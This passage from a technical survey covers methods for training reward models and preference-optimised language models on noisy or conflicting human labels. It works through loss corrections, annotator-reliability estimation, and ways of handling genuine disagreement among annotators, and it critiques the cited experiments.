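SARA's average score did not fall when 20% of the labels were wrong, and it fell less than the other methods' averages at 40%. Scores on individual datasets varied widely, however. DPPO's score on one hopper dataset fell from 108 to 29 with 20% of the labels wrong, then rose to 55 at 40%. The error rate alone can hardly explain this pattern.

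The reported significance test (p < 0.01 against each competitor) treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, but the four results for each dataset share the same recordings and original labels. If we average over error rates first and apply the same test to the six datasets, the p-value for SARA's lead over Preference Transformer is about 0.06.

The scores are also a weaker measure of reward accuracy than they seem. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76, slightly below SARA. On one walker dataset with 40% of labels reversed, Preference Transformer's rewards correlated at −0.14 with the true ones, but its agents still scored 94.

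The correlations between learned and true rewards are better evidence. On that dataset, SARA's correlation was 0.84 with the original labels and 0.51 with 40% of them reversed, while Preference Transformer's was 0.50 with the original labels. SARA had the highest correlation of the three reward-learning methods on all six datasets at every error rate, though on the second kitchen dataset it was close to zero or negative.

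To test whether the groups matter, Rajaram and colleagues contrasted individual segments instead and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to the resulting vectors. With 20% of labels reversed, this change lowered the score from 83 to 64 on one hopper dataset and from 76 to 57 on one walker dataset, but hardly affected it on the two datasets rich in expert behaviour. Because this version changes both the grouping and the loss, the comparison can't separate their effects. A smaller test on one dataset, with the original labels, does separate them. Splitting each group into 16 subsets instead of two lowered the score from 85 to 77, which suggests that large groups help.

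SARA loses some information in return for this stability. It treats a segment that was narrowly preferred to an excellent one the same as a segment that was preferred to one where the agent falls. An agent also gets the highest reward for resembling typical preferred behaviour, even if better behaviour is possible. This matters more in PEBBLE's loop than with fixed recordings, because the agent in the loop should eventually outperform the clips people labelled early on. Rajaram and colleagues have not tested SARA with labels that arrive during training.

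## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

A loss function can include an assumption about how often annotators are wrong, whereas weight decay and averaging limit the influence of every label without one. Adding this assumption usually takes one line of code and leaves the network, the labels and the rest of the training loop unchanged.

Write the logistic loss as ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin. Reversing a label changes its loss by exactly that margin:

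ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z

Suppose the model favours the correct label by a margin z and annotators reverse labels with probability ε. The average loss is then (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), which simplifies to ℓ(z) + εz. Uniform errors therefore add a penalty of ε per unit of margin, which causes the ceiling on fitted margins.

### Adding or subtracting a multiple of the margin

Label smoothing trains on slightly uncertain labels. It replaces (1, 0) by (1 − s, s), where s is a small constant, so the loss becomes

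(1 − s)ℓ(z) + sℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + sz

This loss is lowest at z = ln((1 − s)/s), which is 2.20 for s = 0.1, so a single label can no longer push its margin towards infinity. But smoothing adds the same kind of term that errors add, so with 10% errors and s = 0.1, the ceiling for a pair on which everyone agrees drops from 2.20 to 1.52.

Smoothing also does little to reduce the influence of wrong labels. If the model's predicted reward is 4 higher for the better segment than for the other, a wrong label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.98 with respect to that difference under the logistic loss, and 0.88 with smoothing.

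The unbiased correction subtracts a multiple of the margin instead:

ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 − 0.67 = −0.54 for a correct label and 2.13 + 0.67 = 2.79 for a wrong one. Averaged over 80% correct and 20% wrong labels, the loss is 0.13, which equals the logistic loss on error-free labels. This equality holds at every margin, so with unlimited labels the fit recovers the true reward gaps.

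But most pairs have only one label, and for a single label the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. With ε = 0.2, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin never drops below 0.33, however strongly the model already agrees with the label. Training therefore memorises each label, right or wrong, more strongly than it would without the correction.

Ten labels for the same pair do not fully solve the problem. The correction assumes that two in ten labels are wrong on average. When everyone prefers the same segment, there is a 38% chance that fewer than two are wrong, in which case the total loss still has no minimum. The margin then depends on when training stops or on how large the network's output can get.

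### Building errors into the predicted probability

A safer correction changes the prediction. If the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded label a probability of P, and slips reverse labels at rate ε, the annotator records that label with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

−ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)P]

With unlimited labels, this loss also recovers the true reward gaps, but it stays between 0 and −ln ε. Once a label's margin is very negative, lowering it further barely increases the loss. At a margin of −5 with ε = 0.1, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is about 0.05, compared with 0.99 for the standard logistic loss.

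Christiano and colleagues used this correction in 2017. To represent slips, they assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random answer is wrong only half the time, so this corresponds to ε = 0.05, and the pull at a margin of −5 is about 0.11. They report that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments, but their published tests did not include removing this one. Lee and colleagues left the correction out of the loss they give for B-Pref because they did not want to assume that the type and amount of error are known.

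The correction also reduces the influence of correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In the earlier example of a model that wrongly scores shuffling above walking, the correct labels contribute a total gradient of magnitude 17 at ε = 0.2 and the wrong ones 1.5, compared with 72 and 2 in plain training. The model therefore recovers more slowly than in plain training, but with a filter it would not recover at all.

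Pan and colleagues tested versions of both corrections on ratings of single chatbot responses, with 20% of the training labels flipped. Forward correction, which builds the errors into the prediction, raised the explained variance from 9% to 12% on HelpSteer and from 64% to 67% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Negative label smoothing, which subtracts a multiple of the margin like the unbiased correction, reached 20% on HelpSteer and 70% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its unbounded loss evidently did not ruin training, possibly because of early stopping.

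### Symmetric and truncated losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every margin. The absolute error between the label and the prediction, 1 − P, is an example, since 1 − P and P always add up to 1. With uniform errors, the average of any symmetric loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Label errors scale down the average loss and add a constant to it, so the reward function with the lowest average loss on correct labels also has the lowest on noisy ones. This holds as long as the error rate ε is below 0.5, and training doesn't require knowing ε.

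However, a reward model trained with a symmetric loss doesn't learn how much better one segment is than another. Suppose annotators prefer one segment to another 60% of the time, and the model predicts that preference with probability P. The average absolute error is 0.6(1 − P) + 0.4P = 0.6 − 0.2P, which is lowest at P = 1. The best difference in reward between the segments is therefore infinite, and it would also be infinite if annotators preferred that segment 90% of the time. The loss thus suits annotators who make occasional mistakes better than annotators whose inconsistency reflects how close two segments are.

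Training with absolute error is also slow. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude P(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to the label. This is 0.25 for an untrained model, half that of the logistic loss, and it falls to 0.007 at a margin of −5. A model that starts out confidently wrong therefore gets almost no correction.

Truncated cross-entropy is a compromise. The logistic loss can be expanded as

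−ln P = (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …

Keeping only the first term gives the absolute error, and keeping all of them gives the logistic loss. With four terms, the loss for one label can't exceed 2.08.

The table shows how strongly one label pulls on its margin under each loss, with ε and s both set to 0.1.

| Loss | z = −5 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
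| Label smoothing | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Errors built into the prediction | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Truncated, four terms | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Absolute error | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The last three losses give little weight to a label when the model confidently predicts the opposite. This works like a gradual version of RIME's threshold filter, so it also depends on the model already being roughly right.

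### Results on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues added several of these losses to PEBBLE and trained agents with 30% of the labels wrong. The table also includes the adaptive denoising filter. The scores are returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22% ± 14 | 9% ± 5 |
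| + label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28% ± 21 | 4% ± 2 |
| + absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71% ± 31 | 18% ± 27 |
| + truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36% ± 35 | 20% ± 31 |
| + adaptive denoising | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74% ± 21 | 38% ± 26 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80% ± 28 | 59% ± 42 |

Label smoothing did not help. Cheng and colleagues gave the opposite label a weight of only 0.05, which reduces a wrong label's influence by 0.05 at most. Lee and colleagues had already found smoothing ineffective against wrong labels in B-Pref, where the Mistake teacher's error rate is lower. They suggested trying weight decay and other forms of regularisation instead.

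Absolute error roughly doubled PEBBLE's return on Quadruped and more than tripled its success rate on Button Press. Both gains exceed three standard errors if each score averages five runs, as in Cheng and colleagues' other ablations. On Walker it made almost no difference on average, but the standard deviation was 295, so some runs went much better than others. This could happen if training with this loss can't recover from a bad start, but it could also be chance. Truncated cross-entropy clearly helped only on Quadruped.

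Adaptive denoising had a higher average than every modified loss on all four tasks. But its lead over absolute error was never more than about 1.2 standard errors, and absolute error did not use a setting that matched the true error rate.

Cheng and colleagues did not test the correction that Christiano and colleagues had used. That correction describes uniform flips exactly and would have been a more informative baseline than smoothing.

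### From robust DPO to SymPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same logistic loss, so the same changes work for language models. In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which is label smoothing with s set to the error rate. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO, which uses the unbiased correction. ROPO, also from 2024, mixes the logistic loss with a symmetric one and filters the data.

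Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) uses a symmetric loss alone. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward learned with such a loss from unlimited data ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. The paper also proves that a language model trained on any reward with the correct ranking will have a higher average true reward than the model it started from. This guarantees some improvement, but not the best possible one, and it requires the data to cover every pair of responses.

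The result extends to annotators who make more mistakes in one direction than the other. Suppose an annotator leans towards the first response, and so mislabels 5% of pairs when the first is better and 25% when the second is. If the order is random, each pair has an average error rate of 15%, so the noise is effectively uniform.

The argument doesn't cover the paper's motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of the responses makes the error rates of the two positions equal, but the errors still fall only on pairs in which GPT-4 gave the worse response. The error rate therefore depends on the pair, and the theory assumes that it doesn't.

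Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit is better. The researchers labeled the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, which by itself mislabels about 9% of them, and then flipped up to 40% of the labels. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often the reward model picked the higher digit in new pairs. The sigmoid loss in the table is the same as the absolute error. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, and the unhinged loss is 1 − z.

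| Loss | Symmetric | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

Like the other two losses, the unhinged loss satisfies the theorem, but it did much worse, even without flipped labels. Its pull is 1 at every margin, so a label that the model contradicts affects training as much as any other. The other two therefore probably did better in this test because they resist memorisation, which the theorem does not address because it assumes unlimited data.

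For the language-model test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, in a single pass. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. They gave the true error rate to every method that needs it. They used ROPO's loss without the rest of the method, and this loss gives the symmetric part 14 times the weight of the logistic part.

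| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

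Conservative and robust DPO were no better than plain DPO, even when given the true error rate. This is probably because margins stay small in a single pass over the data, and the logistic loss is almost a straight line near zero. The two methods add or subtract a multiple of the margin, which in that range only changes the slope of the loss, much like changing the learning rate.

The formulas printed for these two baselines are also wrong. The conservative DPO formula would train the model to prefer the rejected responses, but the model's normal win rate rules this out. The robust DPO formula has a plus sign where the paper's proof has a minus. If the code also has the plus sign, the experiment tested a rescaled version of smoothing instead of the unbiased correction.

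With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid version led DPO by 2.5 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. But it led by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no flips, so only about half of the advantage appears to come from handling the added errors. The original labels also contain errors, and handling those may account for some of the rest. The significance tests compare ten sets of responses sampled with different random seeds, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

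The published version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Matching labels to predictions by optimal transport

All the losses so far treat each label separately. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM, which uses responses rated good or bad, also takes into account the labels of similar responses. Its loss comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity between two sets of places at the lowest total cost. For each batch, the program does the following.

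1. A frozen language model turns every prompt and response into a vector.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every response.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j. The cost is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss of that prediction against that label.
4. It finds the cheapest set of matches that covers a share κ of the labels. The remaining labels stay unmatched.
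5. The reward model trains only on the matches.

If a response rated bad closely resembles many that are rated good, every nearby prediction will be high, and any low prediction will be far away. Its label is a poor match either way, so the program tends to leave it out. If no two responses were alike, the program would match each label to its own prediction and drop the labels with the highest losses. Like a filter that drops high-loss labels, the method can miss wrong labels that the model has already memorised, because they match its predictions almost exactly.

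With 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM had the highest explained variance on all three datasets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| ILDE | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| SelectiveRM, all labels matched | 25.9% | 41.3% | 71.0% |
| SelectiveRM, distances ignored | 27.9% | 45.0% | 75.1% |
| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

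Leaving labels out matters more than the distances do. The full method's lead over ILDE, a competitor that estimates a soft label for each response, is small on two of the datasets, and the results come without standard deviations. The vectors came from a language model already trained as a reward model, which may have helped, but SelectiveRM also beat plain training with vectors from ordinary language models. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it raised explained variance on PKU-SafeRLHF from 65% to 74%.

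Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models with only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and measured how often the trained models refused harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score was 72.7% after plain reward training, 74.0% with ILDE and 74.5% with SelectiveRM. With 2,000 prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On another benchmark, FFT, the scores were 21.7%, 25.5% and 26.8%.

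They motivate the method by errors that depend on the response, but the error rates they report depend at most on whether a label is good or bad. When they flipped 10% of one kind and 20% of the other, explained variance stayed close to its level under equal rates. They did not test error rates above 20%. Their theory assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, and its final bound covers only the labels that the program keeps. They acknowledge that errors that follow a consistent pattern could look like correct labels.

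### Estimating the error rate

Symmetric losses don't require a value for ε, but the two corrections and robust DPO do. SelectiveRM requires κ, which works best near 1 − ε. The most direct way to estimate ε is to have experts relabel a random sample, although with 100 relabelled pairs and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Agreement between annotators also gives an estimate, but only if they share the same preferences.

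One can also estimate ε from the labels alone. Under uniform noise, even a perfect model can agree with at most a fraction 1 − ε of the labels, so the fraction that contradict the model's most confident predictions should be close to ε. This check needs labels that were not used for training, since a model can memorise its training labels. For the same reason, one can't choose ε by minimising the training loss, which is lowest at ε = 0 once the network has memorised every label.

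Pan and colleagues use the share of labels that Cleanlab flags as their estimate and set κ to the remainder. On HH-RLHF and SHP, this would discard 39% and 48% of the labels, surely including many correct ones, but they did not test the method on either dataset. They also say that correcting a loss with estimated error rates is brittle when the data are as complex as text.

For the two corrections, guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and everyone prefers the same segment of a pair. Assuming 10% raises the ceiling on the fitted margin from 1.39 to 1.95, which removes part of the distortion. But if the true rate is 10% and the experimenter assumes 20%, every pair with a true gap above 1.95 gets an infinite margin, and the model can no longer tell large gaps from very large ones. (The opposite was true of batch cutting.)

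When the loss includes a label error rate, even a rough estimate of that rate gives most of the protection against wrong labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. At a margin of −5, assuming an error rate of 2% reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin from 0.99 to 0.24.

Assuming a single error rate works less well if the actual rate varies between pairs. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of easy pairs and 38% of hard ones, for an average of 20%, and everyone would choose the same segment if they looked carefully. Correcting for 20% sends the margins of easy pairs to infinity but raises those of hard pairs only from 0.49 to 0.85. A symmetric loss has a related problem because it effectively weights each pair by 1 − 2ε, so an easy pair counts four times as much as a hard one whenever the model can't fit both.

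Margin noise creates pairs where most labels are wrong, and changing the loss can't help on these pairs because the majority favours the worse segment. When the margin is near zero, every loss in the table also treats wrong and correct labels almost alike, as RIME's filter does.

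## Annotators who differ in reliability or in what they want

One way to deal with wrong labels is to ask several people about the same pair. If each answer is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three answers is wrong 22% of the time and the majority of five 16%. A third answer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 42% of pairs, so a majority of three takes 2.42 answers per pair on average.

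The same effort could go into labelling new pairs. Under the earlier rule, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one. At a 30% error rate, three single labels on different pairs are therefore worth 0.48 correct labels, while the majority of three labels on one pair is worth 0.32. For a model that averages over its labels, labelling new pairs is better than taking a majority of three at every error rate.

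But plain training doesn't always average out label errors. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE succeeded on Button Press 93% of the time with 10,000 labels at a 10% error rate, but only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels at 20%. Taking the majority of three answers lowers a 20% error rate to 10.4%, and requires about 23,200 answers for 10,000 pairs if the third is collected only when the first two disagree. Repeating questions should therefore bring PEBBLE close to 93% with slightly more answers than the 20,000 single labels. RIME would gain much less, since it already reached 93% with those single labels. Nobody has run this comparison directly.

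Voting also fails when annotators share their errors. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 90% of misleading pairs, which make up a fifth of the total, and on 15% of the rest. The average error rate is still 30%, but a majority of three is now wrong 24% of the time, and no number of votes can bring the rate below 20%.

### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Majority voting gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. Their method alternates between estimating the answers using the current reliability estimates and updating those estimates using the inferred answers.

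Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 45 pairs, Ann is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Cal are outvoted on 21 each.

1. Start by treating the majority answer as correct. Ann then scores 87%, and Ben and Cal score 79%.
2. Give each annotator's answer a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the score. Ann's weight is 1.90 and the others' are 1.32 each. When Ann disagrees with both, the weights are 1.90 against 2.65, so the probability that Ann is right is 32%.
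3. Recompute each annotator's score as the average probability that their answers are right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

| Updates of the scores | Ann's score | Ben's and Cal's scores | Probability that Ann is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority vote) | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 1 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 3 | 86% | 72% | 47% |
| 6 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Limit | 90% | 70% | 62% |

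The counts are exactly what annotators with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% would produce on average, so the procedure finds the right scores. Ben and Cal looked better at first because they formed the majority whenever they made the same mistake. The labels improve only modestly, from 87 correct pairs with the majority vote to 90 with Ann's answers.

Scores of 10%, 30% and 30%, with every estimated answer reversed, would fit the counts equally well, so the method has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If Ben and Cal shared a bias, their agreement would make them look reliable and Ann look careless.

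### Reliability in language-model training

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves no second opinion to compare it with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, use the prediction of the model in training instead. If the model gives a recorded label probability P, and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

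w = Pη / [Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η)]

For an annotator with reliability η = 0.9, w is 0.99 when P is 0.9, 0.5 when P is 0.1, and 0.08 when P is 0.01. RE-PO trains on the soft label (w, 1 − w), then moves η a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

While η is above 0.5, training always moves the model towards the labelled preference, although Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude w − P, and w is always larger than P for such η, so even a label to which the model assigns a very low probability has a weak effect in its own favour. For DPO, the gradient is identical to that of the earlier loss with errors built into the prediction. RE-PO adds a way to estimate the error rate during training, separately for each annotator if the data identify them.

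The paper proves that the estimated reliability converges to the true one if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. This is a strong assumption, because training is meant to learn those preferences. A model that memorises its labels would give all of them a high P, and η would rise towards 1. But in a test with a small language model and artificially added errors, the estimates followed the true reliabilities closely.

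The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges whether each response beats a reference response. The table gives win rates corrected for response length. IPO, SimPO and CPO are methods related to DPO that use different losses.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | With smoothing | With RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | With smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
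| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight cases, though label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. The largest gain was 7 points, for DPO on Mistral, but it depends on the settings. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above plain DPO's 28.5%.

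These datasets don't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. It estimated individual reliabilities only on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. There, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The experiment did not include a version with one shared reliability, so estimating each annotator's reliability separately may have contributed little to these gains.

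*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates annotators' reliability before training, from pairs that several people labelled. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), follows Dawid and Skene's approach with three possible answers: first better, second better or tie. Each annotator gets a 3 × 3 table of the probability that they give each answer, for each possible true answer. The table can represent a person who often calls a tie to avoid choosing.

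RGPO drops the pairs it infers to be ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the pair gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote (with the scaling constant set to 1). Without the scaling step, which compresses the differences between weights, the method was no better than plain DPO.

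The researchers added RGPO to DPO, SimPO and IPO and tested each combination with two language models, two datasets and three measures. Scores rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant, including 10 for SimPO. With DPO on Llama-3-8B and MultiPref, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. It fell to 35.8% when the reliability estimates were removed and to 37.5% when the agreement weights were removed, so most of this gain came from estimating reliability.

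Part of the benefit may come just from removing contested pairs. On MultiPref, RGPO classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Dropping the pairs for which annotators reported the least confidence raised the win rate only to 36.1%, but the paper doesn't test dropping pairs with split votes.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators. RGPO used each label's position in the list as a substitute. For example, it treated every pair's third label as coming from one person. The six positions showed different scoring habits, but a position's reliability score may reflect several people.

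### Weighted votes for simulated robots

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied reliability estimation to control tasks. The method codes each answer as +1 or −1 and calculates the covariance between each pair of annotators' answers. If errors are independent and the correct answers are evenly split, the covariance for two annotators with accuracies a and b is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix therefore gives reliable annotators large weights, which the method uses in a weighted vote.

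They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, built from B-Pref's settings, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of 300 random crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew when the members differed more in reliability. The simulated crowds somewhat violated the assumption that members make errors independently, because a close pair is hard for everyone.

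Chhan and colleagues then trained agents on labels from two crowds of 15. In the crowd chosen because weighting improved accuracy by about 4 points, weighted votes led to higher returns than simple votes on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. In the other, where weighting was expected to make little difference, the returns were closer. Every member labelled every pair, so each pair took 15 answers. At a 30% error rate, 15 answers about different pairs would be worth 2.4 correct labels, while 15 answers about the same pair can give at most one. Chhan and colleagues did not test spreading the answers across different pairs.

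A further experiment gave eleven members of the crowd the goal of making a simulated hopping robot move forward quickly, and gave four the goal of making it jump high. Early in the robot's training, the eigenvector separated the two groups, with mostly negative weights for the minority. After more training, the robot had learned to do both. Clips that were better by one standard were then usually better by the other, and the answers no longer distinguished the two groups.

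A negative weight counts a person's vote in reverse. That makes sense for someone who has confused the two answer buttons, but here it would count four people's votes against the jumping they wanted. Chhan and colleagues suggest using the weights to find such groups and then learning a separate reward for each.

### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 60% want behaviour A and 40% want B, a single reward model learns a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of A, the same margin it would learn if every annotator were nearly indifferent.

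Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator followed. HH-RLHF, for instance, combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input indicating which kind each comparison is.

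They prove that standard preference learning then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any reward. Under those conditions, labelling errors that are equally likely on every comparison do not change the ranking, because they move every option's score towards one half by the same factor. Differences in what people want do affect the ranking, sometimes in odd ways.

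Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a sprint to a jog and a jog to a shuffle, while 40% prefer the jog, then the shuffle, then the sprint. The sprint beats each of the other gaits 60% of the time. The jog beats the sprint 40% of the time and the shuffle every time, so its average win rate is higher, at 70%. The fitted reward therefore puts the jog 0.31 above the sprint, although most annotators prefer the sprint. Without comparisons involving the shuffle, the sprint would be 0.41 ahead, so adding a gait that everyone ranks below the jog changes which gait the agent learns.

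The jog may be a good compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely rank the jog last, its average falls to 0.4 and the sprint wins.

Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant.

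Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. A mediocre response and a divisive one may both win half their comparisons overall, but the mediocre response loses to nearly all good responses and beats nearly all bad ones, while the divisive one wins about half the time against both. A wide distribution can represent the divisive response's results. A cautious system can then avoid responses with a substantial chance of a very low reward.

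On HH-RLHF, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels marking which comparisons were about which. Choosing cautiously also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. However, a wide distribution shows only that judgements of a response vary, not who holds which view, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count random misjudgement as another form of hidden context.

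### Several experts, one reward

PrefMoE, by Yuan and colleagues, has four networks, called experts, that each predict a reward. A fifth network, the router, takes the whole segment as input and assigns the experts weights that sum to 1. The final reward is the weighted average of their predictions. A small penalty keeps the router from giving all the weight to one expert.

PrefMoE was trained offline on human labels from 100 crowdworkers for locomotion and mazes and from ten annotators for robot-arm tasks. The baselines were a standard step-by-step reward model, an offline version of RIME, and PrefMMT, which is PrefMoE with a single expert. The scores are averages over tasks, with five runs each.

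| Tasks | Standard | RIME, offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (2) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5) | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The paper reports 84.3 for PrefMoE on locomotion, but the six scores it lists average 83.5. Much of PrefMoE's lead over the first two methods comes from judging whole sequences, which PrefMMT also does. The additional experts account for the remaining 6 points on locomotion and mazes and 1 point on the robot arm.

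Yuan and colleagues attribute this gain to experts that specialise in different people's criteria. But the router's only input is the segment, so PrefMoE makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair and can't fit both of their labels. It is still a single reward function, though a more flexible one.

PrefMoE's four experts may represent different criteria, or combining them may simply average out errors, as an ensemble does. When the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100, with the number of pairs held constant, PrefMoE's locomotion score stayed level while PrefMMT's fell, which fits the first explanation. But PrefMoE also kept more of its score when an extra 30% of labels were flipped at random (88%, against 74% for PrefMMT), and random flips don't reflect any criterion. A comparison with an ordinary ensemble of four PrefMMT models would help show which explanation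 is right.

### A reward for each group

A method can represent conflicting wishes only if each label is linked to the person who gave it. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present PREC, which sorts users into a small number of groups and learns one reward and one policy for each group. Users rate single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

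1. A network learns to represent states and actions by predicting how the state will change. It uses everyone's recordings but no labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. Each group gets its own small reward network on top of this shared one.
3. The program calculates how probable each user's labels are under each group's reward and assigns the user to the best match.
4. Each reward network trains on its own members' labels at full weight and on everyone else's at 5%, which keeps a small group from overfitting.
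5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times, then trains one policy per group.

Weak evidence from each label is enough to identify a user's group when there are many labels. If one group's reward function gives a user's labels a typical probability of 0.7 and another's gives them 0.6, five labels favour the first group by only about 2 to 1, but 50 favour it by more than 2,000 to 1.

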